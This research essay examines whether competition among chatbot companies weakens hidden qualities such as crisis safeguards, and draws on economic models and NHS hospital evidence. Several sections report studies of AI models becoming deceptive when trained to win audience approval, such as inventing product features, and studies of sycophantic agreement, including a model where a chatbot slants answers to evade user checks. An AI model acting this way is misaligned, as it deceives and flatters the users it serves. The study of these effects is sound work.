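Suppose a company with a free chatbot has ten teams of engineers and divides them between speed, which users see, and crisis safeguards, which they don't. Faster answers win users from rivals, while safeguards win none but spare the company some lawsuits and scandals. Each team added to either task achieves less than the one before.

If x teams work on speed, extra work on speed adds profit at a rate of s(10 − x) million dollars per team, where s measures how readily users switch to a faster chatbot. Extra work on safeguards adds 10 million dollars per team, minus one million for each team already there. Since 10 − x teams are already there, that comes to x million. The company earns most when the two rates are equal:

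s(10 − x) = x, which gives x = 10s / (1 + s)

| Readiness to switch (s) | Teams on speed | Teams on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The safeguards are as useful in the last row as in the first, and they prevent as many lawsuits. The firm moves teams from safeguards to speed because speed has become more profitable. If every rival does the same, none of them ends up with more users, and their users get faster answers but weaker safeguards.

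Having some users who could judge the safeguards would help. If a quarter of users could, and cared about safeguards as much as about speed, the company would keep 3.3 teams on safeguards at s = 4 instead of two.

The result depends on the assumption that more effort on one attribute means less on the other. Suppose the company can instead hire as many teams as it likes for $5 million each. It adds teams to the safeguards until another one would bring in only $5 million, which happens at five teams whatever the value of s. If s rises from 1 to 4, the company hires the equivalent of 3.75 more teams for speed and keeps five on the safeguards.

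*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) reaches the same result with a more formal model, in which the visible attribute is a price that can move freely. Two sellers each set a visible price and a hidden one, and only some customers take the hidden price into account. The hidden price depends on the share of customers who do, not on how readily customers switch. When customers switch more readily, a seller with bad hidden terms loses more of the attentive ones, but competition has also cut the profit on each customer, so each loss matters less. The two effects cancel exactly. Armstrong notes that the analysis largely carries over to hidden quality.

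When the price is fixed, competition improves hidden quality, provided that some customers can detect it, because competition increases the number of customers a seller loses by cutting quality without lowering the profit on each one. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) studies sellers who compete on quality alone, at a fixed price, for buyers who get a noisy signal of it. In the equilibrium that is best for buyers, adding sellers either raises quality or leaves it unchanged and makes buyers more willing to buy. If the signals are too noisy, nobody buys. The model has only one kind of quality, so sellers can't neglect a hidden attribute to improve a visible one.

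The extent to which a chatbot company faces a fixed budget depends on the safeguard. A large company can usually hire more engineers or rent more computing power, so a shortage of either is a poor explanation for weak safeguards. Time before a launch is harder to add, because a delay can lose the company users. Warmth can conflict with reliability however much money the company has, as in the experiment on models trained to sound warm. Other work might improve both safety and the features users can see. A model that keeps better track of a long conversation could be more useful for planning a holiday and also more likely to remember that the user mentioned suicide an hour ago. In that case, competition for ordinary users would improve the safeguard as a side effect.

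## Do users reward chatbots for traits that harm them?

A company that moves engineers from crisis safeguards to speed at least gives users something they want. Other changes keep people using a product longer while making it worth less to them. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model the choice to make such changes for free online services that earn money from users' time. They call a service more addictive if people get less out of joining it but, once they join, gain more from each extra minute. Their examples include loot boxes, which give video game players random virtual prizes, and WhatsApp's double ticks on messages.

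### Competing for the same two hours

In the model, each company decides how addictive to make its service. The user sees how addictive each service is, chooses which ones to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

Suppose a user has two hours an evening for chatbots and nothing better to do with them. With one of the formulas in the paper, scaled to dollars, spending *a* hours with a chatbot of addictiveness *d* is worth

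10 × (1 − e^(−(a − d)))

A higher d lowers this value but raises the value of the next minute. If there is only one chatbot, the user will spend both hours on it anyway, so the company gains nothing by making it addictive. Ichihashi and Kim assume that the company then leaves the chatbot harmless, as it would if addictive features cost anything to build. The evening is then worth $8.65 to the user.

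With two harmless chatbots, the user spends an hour on each and the evening is worth $12.64. If one company raises d from zero to 0.5, the user gives its chatbot 15 more minutes and the rival's 15 fewer, and the value of the evening falls to $10.55. The user still doesn't quit the addictive chatbot, because two hours with the harmless one alone would be worth only $8.65. Economists call the company's gain business stealing, because the company takes users or their time from a rival and adds nothing to the total.

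The rival has the same incentive, so both companies raise d to 0.51, where any further increase by either would make the user drop its chatbot. Each company is back to one hour of the user's time, and the evening is worth $7.75, less than it was with a single chatbot.

Competition helps if the user has plenty of spare time. In that case, a company with no rivals makes its chatbot more addictive to increase total use, and can continue until the user is about to give it up altogether. A rival gives the user an alternative, which limits how far either company can degrade its product. But adding more services makes time scarce again. Chatbots also compete with games, social media and, according to the leaked OpenAI strategy paper, other people, so scarce time is probably the more realistic assumption.

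The result holds only if people use several services. If each user could join only one, companies would have to offer a harmless service to be chosen at all. Users in the model know how addictive each service is before they join, so the result does not require a hidden flaw, and telling users about the addictiveness would not change it.

Charging a price removes the incentive if the company earns the same however long people stay. In the example, both companies would then set d to zero and charge $4 each, the most they could charge without losing the user. The evening would be worth $12.64 again, but the user would keep only $4.65 after paying, compared with $7.75 from the free, addictive chatbots. Ichihashi and Kim show that users are worse off paying for the better product whenever their total time is fixed and there are at least two companies.

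Charging a subscription probably removes only part of a company's incentive to increase the time people spend with its chatbot, because heavy users may be more likely to renew. A free version leaves the company to earn money from users' time in other ways.

Limiting users' total time also helps in the model, though companies still compete for shares of the time that remains. A separate limit for each service would work better. Users can't improve the products by adopting limits individually, because one person's limit doesn't affect how companies design them. If addictive features are expensive enough to build, companies would earn more by agreeing to restrict them.

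### Training a model to win an audience

Training a chatbot on whatever people respond to can make it more appealing, but may also make it worse without the company intending it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what else changes under this kind of training. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who compared pairs of messages and picked the one they preferred.

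El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked messages about products, candidates and stories not used in training. The table gives results for the variant with comments. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
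|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models became more persuasive in every row and less truthful in five of the six, although El and Zou had instructed them to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material that was not in the product description. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behavior also rose with both models, from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama and from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen.

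Some of these changes are much firmer than others. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times. For Qwen's social media posts, it found falsehoods in at least 4.69% after training every time, and never more than 1.76% before. For Llama's sales pitches, two of the three checks gave 2.54% both before and after, so the increase rests on a single check. (The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.)

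El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, but election disinformation did not increase on average. They also showed real people 925 pairs of sales pitches by Llama. People chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, about as often as the simulated audience did.

Neither the simulated customers nor the real people received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case isn't silicone. The real people only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented facts. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could also train its model this way, and the experiment never varies the number of rivals, so it shows what training for approval can do but not whether more competition makes the effect worse.

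### Do people return to a chatbot that agrees with them?

In experiments on sycophancy, real users have said which chatbot they would use again, and their answers seem to conflict. In one experiment in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat some people's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the others' as the opposite.

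People who talked to the agreeable version trusted it more and rated its answers 9% higher. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They were more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and less willing to apologize or make amends. A similar experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, showed the same pattern. The expanded version in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

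Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found almost the opposite. About 1,500 people each did ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. In about two thirds of the tasks, they then talked to a chatbot for around three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot resembled ChatGPT, and 62% of its arguments supported the person's leaning. The other was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

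Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. After using it, they were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, which 65% did on average. For 1% of participants, this request determined which chatbot they got, so it was more than a stated intention. The differences are tiny, and the one in requests could be due to chance. On this evidence, a company that made its chatbot more sycophantic would lose few users but wouldn't gain any.

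The version that resembled ChatGPT brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push such people further apart. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the distance between them compared with no chatbot. In these tasks, extra sycophancy mostly removed a benefit of using the chatbot.

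The two studies' results may differ because each made a different comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and people may simply have disliked the condemnation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In the experiment, 500 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. Afterward, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

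| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Conflict in the user's life | Personal situation | Mostly economic decisions |
| Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | One that condemned the user | Neutral and challenging ones | One about as sycophantic as ChatGPT |
| Measure | Stated likelihood of reuse | Which one to continue with | Request for the same one later |
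| Effect of more sycophancy | More reuse | More users | Slightly fewer requests |

These results are consistent if people like roughly as much agreement as chatbots already provide. The agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. People preferred it to one that gave much less support, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred a typical chatbot to one that gave even more. If this is right, users reward companies for making chatbots sycophantic only up to a level that companies have already reached.

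The topics could also explain the difference. People estimating a tax bill want the right number, and in the experiment they earned a bonus for getting it, while people describing a quarrel with a sister may want comfort. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy might have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer the same people a neutral, a typical and a more sycophantic chatbot for both taxes and quarrels, and let them keep whichever they preferred. Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer a chatbot less sycophantic than the typical one, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have liked that even better.

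To check whether companies are making their models more sycophantic, they also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. This is evidence against the idea that competition keeps making models more sycophantic. However, the results would look the same if competition had already pushed every company to the level of sycophancy users like best and was keeping it there. The test covers only first replies, mostly about economic decisions, so it could miss changes in long personal conversations. It could also miss a brief episode such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew.

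The chatbot people choose after a short conversation may not be good for them over time. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal topics with an assigned chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Many of the topics involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do harm. People assigned the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went by. Over the three weeks, they rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, though they did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small, but a user would struggle to trace it to the chatbot.

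### How agreement can pay when users don't want it

A company might gain from sycophancy even if users gave its chatbot no credit for agreeing with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, by the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026), models a company that advertises how reliable its chatbot is, for example by its score on a mathematics test. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the chatbot is as reliable on law, and the company wants the chatbot to appear so.

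Suppose a tenant expects to recover about $1,000 from a landlord, give or take $500, and the chatbot's evidence points to $2,000. The best estimate is between the two, and the more reliable the evidence, the closer the estimate should be to $2,000. A chatbot as reliable as advertised would give its evidence a weight of 97% and answer $1,970. The actual chatbot is much less reliable on tenancy law, so its evidence should get a weight of only 30%, which makes its honest answer $1,300.

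Reliable chatbots therefore give bolder answers, and a company that wants to look reliable has a reason to exaggerate. How far it goes depends on how often users check answers against another source:

| When the user checks | Answer that pays best |
|---|---|
| Never | $1,540 |
| A quarter of the time, whatever the answer | $1,360 |
| Always | $1,320 |
| Rarely if the answer is expected, up to a quarter of the time if it is surprising | Less than $1,300 |

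In the last row, the company does best by moving its answer toward what the tenant already believed. Checks hurt an unreliable chatbot because its answers tend to be further from the truth than a reliable one's. If surprising answers attract more checks, the company can avoid some checks by keeping its answers close to what the user expects. Under the company's best policy, which Cheng and Reshidi calculated for these levels of reliability, about 85% of answers were closer to the user's view than the honest answer would have been. The most surprising answers were still exaggerated, because users would check them about as often either way.

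In this model, the more reliable a company says its chatbot is, the more damaging each check becomes. If the claims are strong enough, the chatbot is sycophantic wherever more surprising answers attract more checks. The effect disappears if the chatbot is almost as reliable as advertised. It also disappears if the chatbot knows almost nothing about the topic, because its honest answers would then all be so close to the user's view that they would reveal how little it knows. More checking would not solve the problem by itself, because a user who checked every answer equally often would get exaggeration instead of agreement.

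The model makes the demanding assumption that users know how the company slants its answers and judge each answer accordingly. It includes only one company, and rivals matter only because they give that company a reason to care about its reputation. It shows that agreement could be profitable, but not that companies train their chatbots to agree for this reason. If the model is right, though, a company that stopped rewarding agreement in training would still have an incentive to produce it, and competition over advertised test scores could strengthen that incentive.

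### Which kind of sycophancy users notice

Some users test chatbots for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. People complained about stock praise at the start of replies. Some proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, or pretended to be someone else. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. The researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their data don't show what share of users notice it.

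Several of these tests work best for people who already know the answer. A business owner who submits a deliberately bad plan knows it is bad, but a tenant with a legal question usually doesn't know the right answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often whether or not it had taken their side.

Flattery is also easier to notice than a one-sided choice of arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann measured both, and how often the chatbot agreed with the user. The balance of arguments best predicted how a conversation affected people's decisions, and flattery was the worst predictor. A company that responded only to complaints could therefore remove the praise that annoys people but leave most of the effect on their decisions.

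Users may still correct for some of the slant without identifying it in a particular answer. In the same experiment, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the typical chatbot than less frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some sycophancy and discount the advice to allow for it. But when the chatbot was more sycophantic than usual, people did not discount its advice enough, so a company that quietly increased sycophancy could mislead even experienced users.

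Other people notice the agreement and want it. Noshin and colleagues found that some users coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought affirming replies as emotional support. Other users on the forum worried that these groups were the most likely to become dependent on those replies. For someone who wants affirmation, a label such as "this chatbot tends to agree with you" might read as a recommendation. A warning about the effects could work differently. The people who chose the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment knew how it had made them feel, but nobody had told them what three weeks with it might do to their satisfaction with other people.

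## When does competition protect hidden safety instead?

Users who find out that a chatbot has harmed them can leave, and the prospect of losing them may keep a company careful before any harm occurs. This could work even for qualities nobody can check in advance, as long as buyers eventually find out and remember who sold them the product.

### The profit a company would lose

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than other workers of equal skill, "on account of the precious metals with which they are intrusted". Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, quote the passage and build a model from the idea. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't see quality before they pay, but if a firm cheats one of them, they all hear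 about it and never trust that firm again.

Firms supply high quality only if the price is above cost. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, every firm cheats on quality, because it keeps the saving and loses only future sales that would have earned it nothing. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, so firms don't supply anything better.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached the same conclusion. In Shapiro's version, a firm keeps its quality up if

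(p − c) / r ≥ c − c₀

Here p is the yearly price, c is the cost of the good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the firm could pass off as good, and r is the interest rate at which it discounts the future. The left side is the reputation premium, the future profit a firm loses if buyers discover that it has cut quality. The right side is what the firm saves by cutting quality for a year.

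Suppose a subscription chatbot costs $100 per user a year to run with crisis safeguards and $70 without them, and the interest rate is 10%. Dropping the safeguards saves the company $30 per user this year but forfeits the profits from later years. If the company charges $103, those profits are $3 a year, which is worth $30 today and is just enough to make keeping the safeguards worthwhile. If competition pushes the price down to $101, the future profits are worth only $10, and the company drops the safeguards.

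The longer users take to notice missing safeguards, the more profit a company needs to make keeping them worthwhile. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working paper behind the 1983 article, gives safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. If users take five years to notice that the safeguards are missing, the company saves $30 in each of those years before it loses anything. If they have only a one in ten chance of noticing each year, it can expect to save even more.

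The argument also fails if buyers don't know whom to blame. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell chatbots, and a scandal at one of them makes a tenth of every company's users give up chatbots altogether. The careless company then loses only a tenth of its future profit, and its rivals bear the rest of the loss. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2010), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, study this problem in markets for fruit and vegetables, where shoppers can never identify the grower. A grower that spends money on safety improves a reputation it shares with its competitors. Chatbot users know which app they opened, but news of a death linked to one chatbot may put them off all of them.

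| What happens after the company drops the safeguards | Yearly profit per user needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Users notice within a year and all leave | $3 |
| Users notice after five years and all leave | $18 |
| Users have a one in ten chance of noticing each year, and then all leave | $30 |
| Users notice within a year, but ten companies share the loss | $30 |

Klein and Leffler add that the necessary premium rises if buyers forget or if new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. A large firm has an advantage because a customer's friends and family probably use the same product and will hear about its faults. Word of mouth may work for a chatbot that gets recipes wrong, but people are less likely to tell their friends about a conversation on suicide.

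A free chatbot can have a reputation premium too, since the company earns money from advertising and upgrades. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, a price floor protected such profits and rewarded companies for hiding a flaw they all shared. The same profits can deter a company from introducing a flaw that its rivals don't have, because users who found out could switch to a safer product.

With a minimum standard, a smaller reputation premium is enough to keep a company from cutting safeguards. If the law required safeguards costing $20 of the $30, a company could save only $10 by dropping the rest, and a yearly profit of $1 per user would be enough to prevent that. Liability for damages would instead increase what the company stands to lose. Shapiro notes that minimum standards hurt some buyers by removing cheap products they would have preferred.

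### How many rivals are best?

Companies that need a profit of $3 per user also have a reason to undercut each other until it is gone. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows how this can happen even if buyers are rational and learn about every past lapse. Suppose all companies charge $103, and one of them offers a year's subscription for $101. Dropping the safeguards would save it $30 per user at either price, and if the new users stay, it will earn the usual $3 a year on each of them from next year. It has as much to lose by dropping the safeguards as it did before, so users can believe that it will keep them.

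The company gives up $2 this year on each existing user and gains a lasting profit on each new one. Its rivals have the same incentive, so the price falls below $103. At that lower price, no company has enough profit to lose, so the market can't sustain high quality.

Customer loyalty makes matters worse in this model. If the new users left after a year, a company that doubled its users with a low price would be tempted to cheat, because for each user it normally has, it would save $60 and risk only $30 in future profit. Users would expect this and turn down the offer, so the price would stay at $103.

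Shapiro ruled out such price cuts by assuming that buyers distrust any new firm that charges too little, and conceded that this belief was not fully rational. Rasmusen (1989), in a draft of *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, thinks Shapiro conceded too much, because if all buyers avoid cheap firms, those firms have no reason to offer high quality, and the belief is correct. Chatbot users probably don't distrust low prices, since they are used to getting good products for free. A free chatbot can't cut its price, but a company can spend the same profit on giving new users a more capable model.

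Kranton concludes that professional associations may be useful when they set standards, limit entry and punish members who break the rules. The associations could also use these powers to keep their members' prices high.

Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, find that a few firms can sustain high quality even when a monopoly and a fully competitive market would both produce only low quality. The few firms may avoid undercutting each other without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. If one of them cuts quality, it loses its reputation and also risks a price war. A monopolist has no such arrangement to lose, and firms in a competitive market earn too little for the threat to matter. There are only a few leading chatbot companies, but users would pay for this protection through higher prices. The model also assumes that buyers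 see a product's quality after using it, which is seldom true of a crisis safeguard.

More rivals can make sellers more trustworthy if prices are fixed, as in Wolitzky's model. In a simple case, buyers judge quality imperfectly, and a seller's chance of a sale is its quality divided by the total quality of all sellers. Suppose a seller with one equally good rival halves its quality. Its chance of a sale falls from 50% to 33%, so it loses a third of its business. With nine rivals, its chance falls from 10% to 5.3%, and it loses almost half. A seller without rivals would lose no sales if buyers always bought, so it has a reason to maintain quality only if buyers sometimes walk away.

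This doesn't help if users can't infer anything about quality from their impressions, which may be true of crisis safeguards. Wolitzky also assumes that quality adds to the cost of each sale. If quality is a fixed cost instead, it falls toward zero as the number of sellers grows. Developing a safeguard is largely a fixed cost. If a safeguard costs $30 million a year and the market has 10 million users, a single company pays $3 per user, while each of ten companies with equal market shares pays $30 per user.

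### When accidents cost the seller money

In Tsoy's model, firms build services on another company's AI. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. The AI's supplier decides how much safety training to give it, and each agency can add more. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money through a damaged reputation or a fine.

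An agency that reduces its accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing from these transfers, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. The supplier, by contrast, invests too little in safety training. The training helps every agency, but the supplier negotiates a fee with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit, even though the agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more training.

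However, adding rivals can reduce safety. Suppose the agencies are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from zero to one) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents. With five agencies, each uses nearly twice as much safety data as would maximize their joint profit, but 20% less than if there were only two. With ten, each uses 38% less than with two. The amount falls because each agency has fewer sales over which to recover its spending. These figures apply as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves. If there are enough agencies, the supplier may do all of it, and its investment then rises with the number it serves.

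All of this depends on accidents costing the agencies money. In the same example, if an accident cost them a quarter as much, they would use half as much safety data. If it cost them nothing, they would invest nothing in safety, no matter how many rivals they had. A customer who loses a refund because of bad advice will probably complain to the agency, but a company may never hear from a user whom its chatbot failed in a crisis. The main model also excludes catastrophic risks and leaves harm to consumers out of its measure of welfare.

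In an extension, Tsoy makes the supplier liable for part of the agencies' existing accident costs. This changes neither safety nor profits, because the supplier raises its fees to match. New liability can increase safety, unless much of the new cost is for accidents that training can't prevent.

### Chatbots with different biases

A company may also bias its chatbot deliberately. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can get good advice when every available chatbot serves its maker's interests. They describe a doctor who consults chatbots owned by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better, but also wants them to take its own drug.

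| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of A | 9 | 8 |
| Value to the maker of B | 6 | 11 |
| Average for the two makers | 7.5 | 9.5 |

In this example, each maker adds three points for its own drug. The average of the two makers' scores is 1.5 points above the patient's value for both drugs, so averaging gives the correct ranking even though the maker of A does not. The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' preferences comes close to the user's, apart from a constant. This means the user's preferences lie approximately in the convex hull of the companies' preferences.

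Suppose the doctor tries all the chatbots and then chooses the most useful one. If bad advice leads patients to take drug A, switching to B would gain them two points. The makers' average would also rise by two, so at least one maker must gain from the switch. Here the maker of B gains five. It can cause the switch by offering an honest chatbot, which the doctor will choose, so the bad advice can't last. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who consult every chatbot before deciding, but those results need further assumptions about what users could learn from an honest chatbot.

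The result fails if all the companies share the same bias. Suppose a lonely user would get eight points of benefit from ending a conversation and calling a friend, and six from continuing to chat. Every company adds three points for continuing because it earns money from longer use. Every company, and every average of them, then values continuing at nine and stopping at eight. Adding a hundred more companies with the same bias would not help. One company that earned nothing from longer conversations would be enough to restore the result, but only if users could tell that its chatbot was better for them. The model assumes that users know how each chatbot behaves or can measure how well they do with it. This is reasonable for a hospital that runs trials, but not for someone choosing a chatbot before a crisis.

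Collina and colleagues also tested whether real preferences meet the condition. In one experiment, they asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as those of a human user. They then reworded its instructions in up to 100 ways to imitate the models of different companies. The best weighted average of these versions' answers came substantially closer to the "human" answers than the best single version. They found the same pattern when they compared how language models and real people answered opinion poll questions. The best weighted average can never do worse than the best single model, since it can give that model all the weight, so the interesting finding is the size of the improvement.

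Rewording one set of instructions tends to produce different errors that partly cancel out when averaged, but errors that come from similar training data or business models would not. Conlon and Schwardmann tested commercial AI models and found that every one favored the user's leaning. If users would be better off with balanced arguments, averaging these models would not provide them.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. Every user still gets good advice under a version of the same condition if each company can adapt its chatbot to each user. If each company must offer one chatbot to everyone, all of the chatbots may tell users almost nothing useful. For example, a company might withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Users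 can still get good advice when each company offers only one chatbot, but this requires a stronger condition and some further assumptions. Safety rules that apply to all users resemble this harder case, in which companies can't adapt their chatbots to each user.

Even where the argument works, it gives users what they want, which doesn't help other people whom the chatbot might harm.

### Do firms with more rivals break fewer rules?

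Data on American companies give the optimistic view some support. In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues studied 8,427 firms between 2000 and 2018. They measured the competitive threat to each firm by comparing its product description with changes in its rivals' published descriptions, and took violations from a database of federal enforcement cases. Firms under greater threat were less likely to have committed a violation, and they paid lower penalties. An additional test based on tariff cuts, which expose firms to foreign competition, supported this result, but Chen and colleagues are cautious about claiming that competition caused it.

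They also found that violations against consumers, employees or the environment were each associated with slower sales growth, especially in competitive markets, where customers can switch more easily. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which firms facing intense competition were more likely to publicize their rivals' wrongdoing. This is the opposite of what the curse of debiasing predicts, perhaps because a scandal at one firm gives customers a reason to leave that firm but not to stop buying the product.

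The database contains only violations that the authorities discovered and pursued, so the study can't show whether competition reduces harm that nobody detects or that breaks no rule. Competition also wasn't associated with firms treating employees, customers and other affected groups better in ways that went beyond avoiding violations. That fits the reputation argument, in which firms avoid behavior that could lose them business if it became known.

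### Where the optimistic models apply

Competition is most likely to protect a hidden safety property under these conditions:

- Customers discover failures soon enough, directly or through someone they trust, and know which company was responsible.
- The company expects to earn enough from those customers in later years to outweigh what it saves by cutting safety.
- At least one rival doesn't have the flaw, and customers can tell which one.
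- The market isn't divided among so many companies that each has too few users to pay for the safeguards.

Businesses that buy AI models come closer to meeting these conditions than ordinary users do. A bank or an airline can run thousands of test conversations, keep records of mistakes and change suppliers when a contract ends. Ordinary users benefit from this if they get the same model and if businesses test for the failures that could hurt ordinary users. An airline has good reason to check whether a chatbot invents refund rules, but little reason to check how it responds to a suicidal teenager after three hours of conversation.

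## What happened to hidden quality when older industries became more competitive?

In the 1990s, the British government made hospitals compete when hardly anyone outside them could tell how well they treated patients. In the 2000s, it tried competition again in England under different rules. The two reforms come close to an experiment on how competition affects quality that patients can't see.

### When hospitals competed on price

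The National Health Service (NHS) provides free, tax-funded care. Local health authorities ran its hospitals until 1991, when a reform made the authorities buyers of hospital care instead. Hospitals then competed for contracts from the authorities and from some family doctors who had their own budgets. Buyers could negotiate price and quality, but they had little information about the quality of treatment. The government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

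Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared death rates after heart attacks in the later years of the reform. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate was about one percentage point higher at hospitals with a lot of competition (the 75th percentile) than at those with fairly little (the 25th). They called the effect small, though it means about one more death per hundred heart attack patients. Hospitals facing more competition might still have had worse results for other reasons.

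*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. If competition was causing deaths, the gap in death rates between hospitals with many rivals and those with few should have grown and then shrunk. According to a summary of the 2003 working paper version, which counted rivals within 30 minutes' drive, the gap was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths linked to competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

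Meanwhile, competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could see. Ambulances generally take heart attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital with a high death rate didn't lose these patients to its rivals. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals shortened waiting times by sacrificing quality that nobody measured. The same thing happened to the crisis safeguards in the example of the ten engineering teams. The finding also fits Dranove and Satterthwaite's warning about buyers who see prices more clearly than quality.

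The study's main weakness is that it covers only one condition, heart attacks. Hospitals may have improved the planned operations they were competing for by more than they harmed emergency care, so overall quality could have risen.

### When the government fixed the prices

From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed non-emergency hospital treatment a choice of several hospitals. The government set the price of each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) compares this reform with the earlier one, which differed from it in several ways at once.

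| | 1991–97 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with their family doctor's help |
| Prices | Negotiated | Fixed by the government |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, then a website with infection and death rates from 2007 |
| Could hospitals keep a surplus? | No | The best-performing ones could |
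| NHS funding | Limited growth | About 5% more each year |

A simulation on the London School of Economics blog suggests that one hospital could lose almost 10% of its market share because of patient choice, though changes of 2–3% were more typical.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied to all of them, so the paper compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly, 0.5 for two hospitals with equal shares and 0.33 for three. A very good hospital can look like a monopoly because it attracts patients from its rivals, so the paper used shares predicted from facts such as how far patients lived from each hospital.

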